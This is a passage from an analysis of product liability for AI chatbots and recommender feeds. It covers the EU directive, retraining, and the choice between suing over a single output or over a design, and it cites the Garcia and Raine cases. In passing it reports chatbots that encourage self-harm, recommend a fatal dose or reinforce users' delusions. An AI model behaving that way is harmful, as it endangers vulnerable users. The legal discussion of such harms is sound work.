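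Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they released the product. They cannot use this defence for defects that come from software, including updates, while the software is under their control. So a company that retrains a model on its users' ratings remains responsible for defects the retraining introduces. If continuous learning changes a product substantially, the directive's preamble treats the changed version as newly released.

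The directive also eases the burden of proof. A claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. The company may then rebut the presumption. Damage can include medically recognised harm to psychological health, but a change in political opinions or tastes would not qualify by itself. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

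### Liability for a design or for a single output

A plaintiff can sue over a single output, such as a message that encouraged self-harm, or over the design that produced it. Liability for an output fits cases where one message causes the harm. If a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a medicine and the user takes it, the harm follows directly from the message, and a court can easily apply the but-for test (whether the harm would have occurred without the message).

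In a feedback loop, harm usually builds up over many outputs, and a claim about any one of them is weak. If the feed had not shown a particular video, it would have shown a similar one. A reply that supports a delusion is partly an answer to the user's own message, so the company can argue that the user requested it. Each output may also be true or harmless on its own. It is easier to show that the harm would not have happened but for the design, because changing the design changes every later step, including what the user does next. Speech protections also apply more directly to claims about outputs than to claims about design. The judge in *Garcia* accepted that Character.AI was a product only insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The EU directive's preamble similarly says that information is not a product.

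Liability for a design therefore suits a feedback loop better, because it traces the harm to a decision by a party that could have changed the whole process and tested alternatives. Such tests also provide evidence that a safer design was feasible. One test is to replay delusional users' conversations and have other models generate the replies, though a jury would have to weigh GPT-4-turbo's lower rate of delusional replies against its poor handling of self-harm.

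In a design claim, proof that a feature harms users on average does not show that it harmed the plaintiff. In some cases only the individual messages can show that, so plaintiffs such as the Raine and Habib families use outputs as evidence of how the design affected one person. A design claim is also harder to prove if the design changed many times while the person was using it. The plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases could state in their petition that they had all used the same version, but someone who used a continuously retrained feed from the age of six would have to show that the feature she blames was there throughout.
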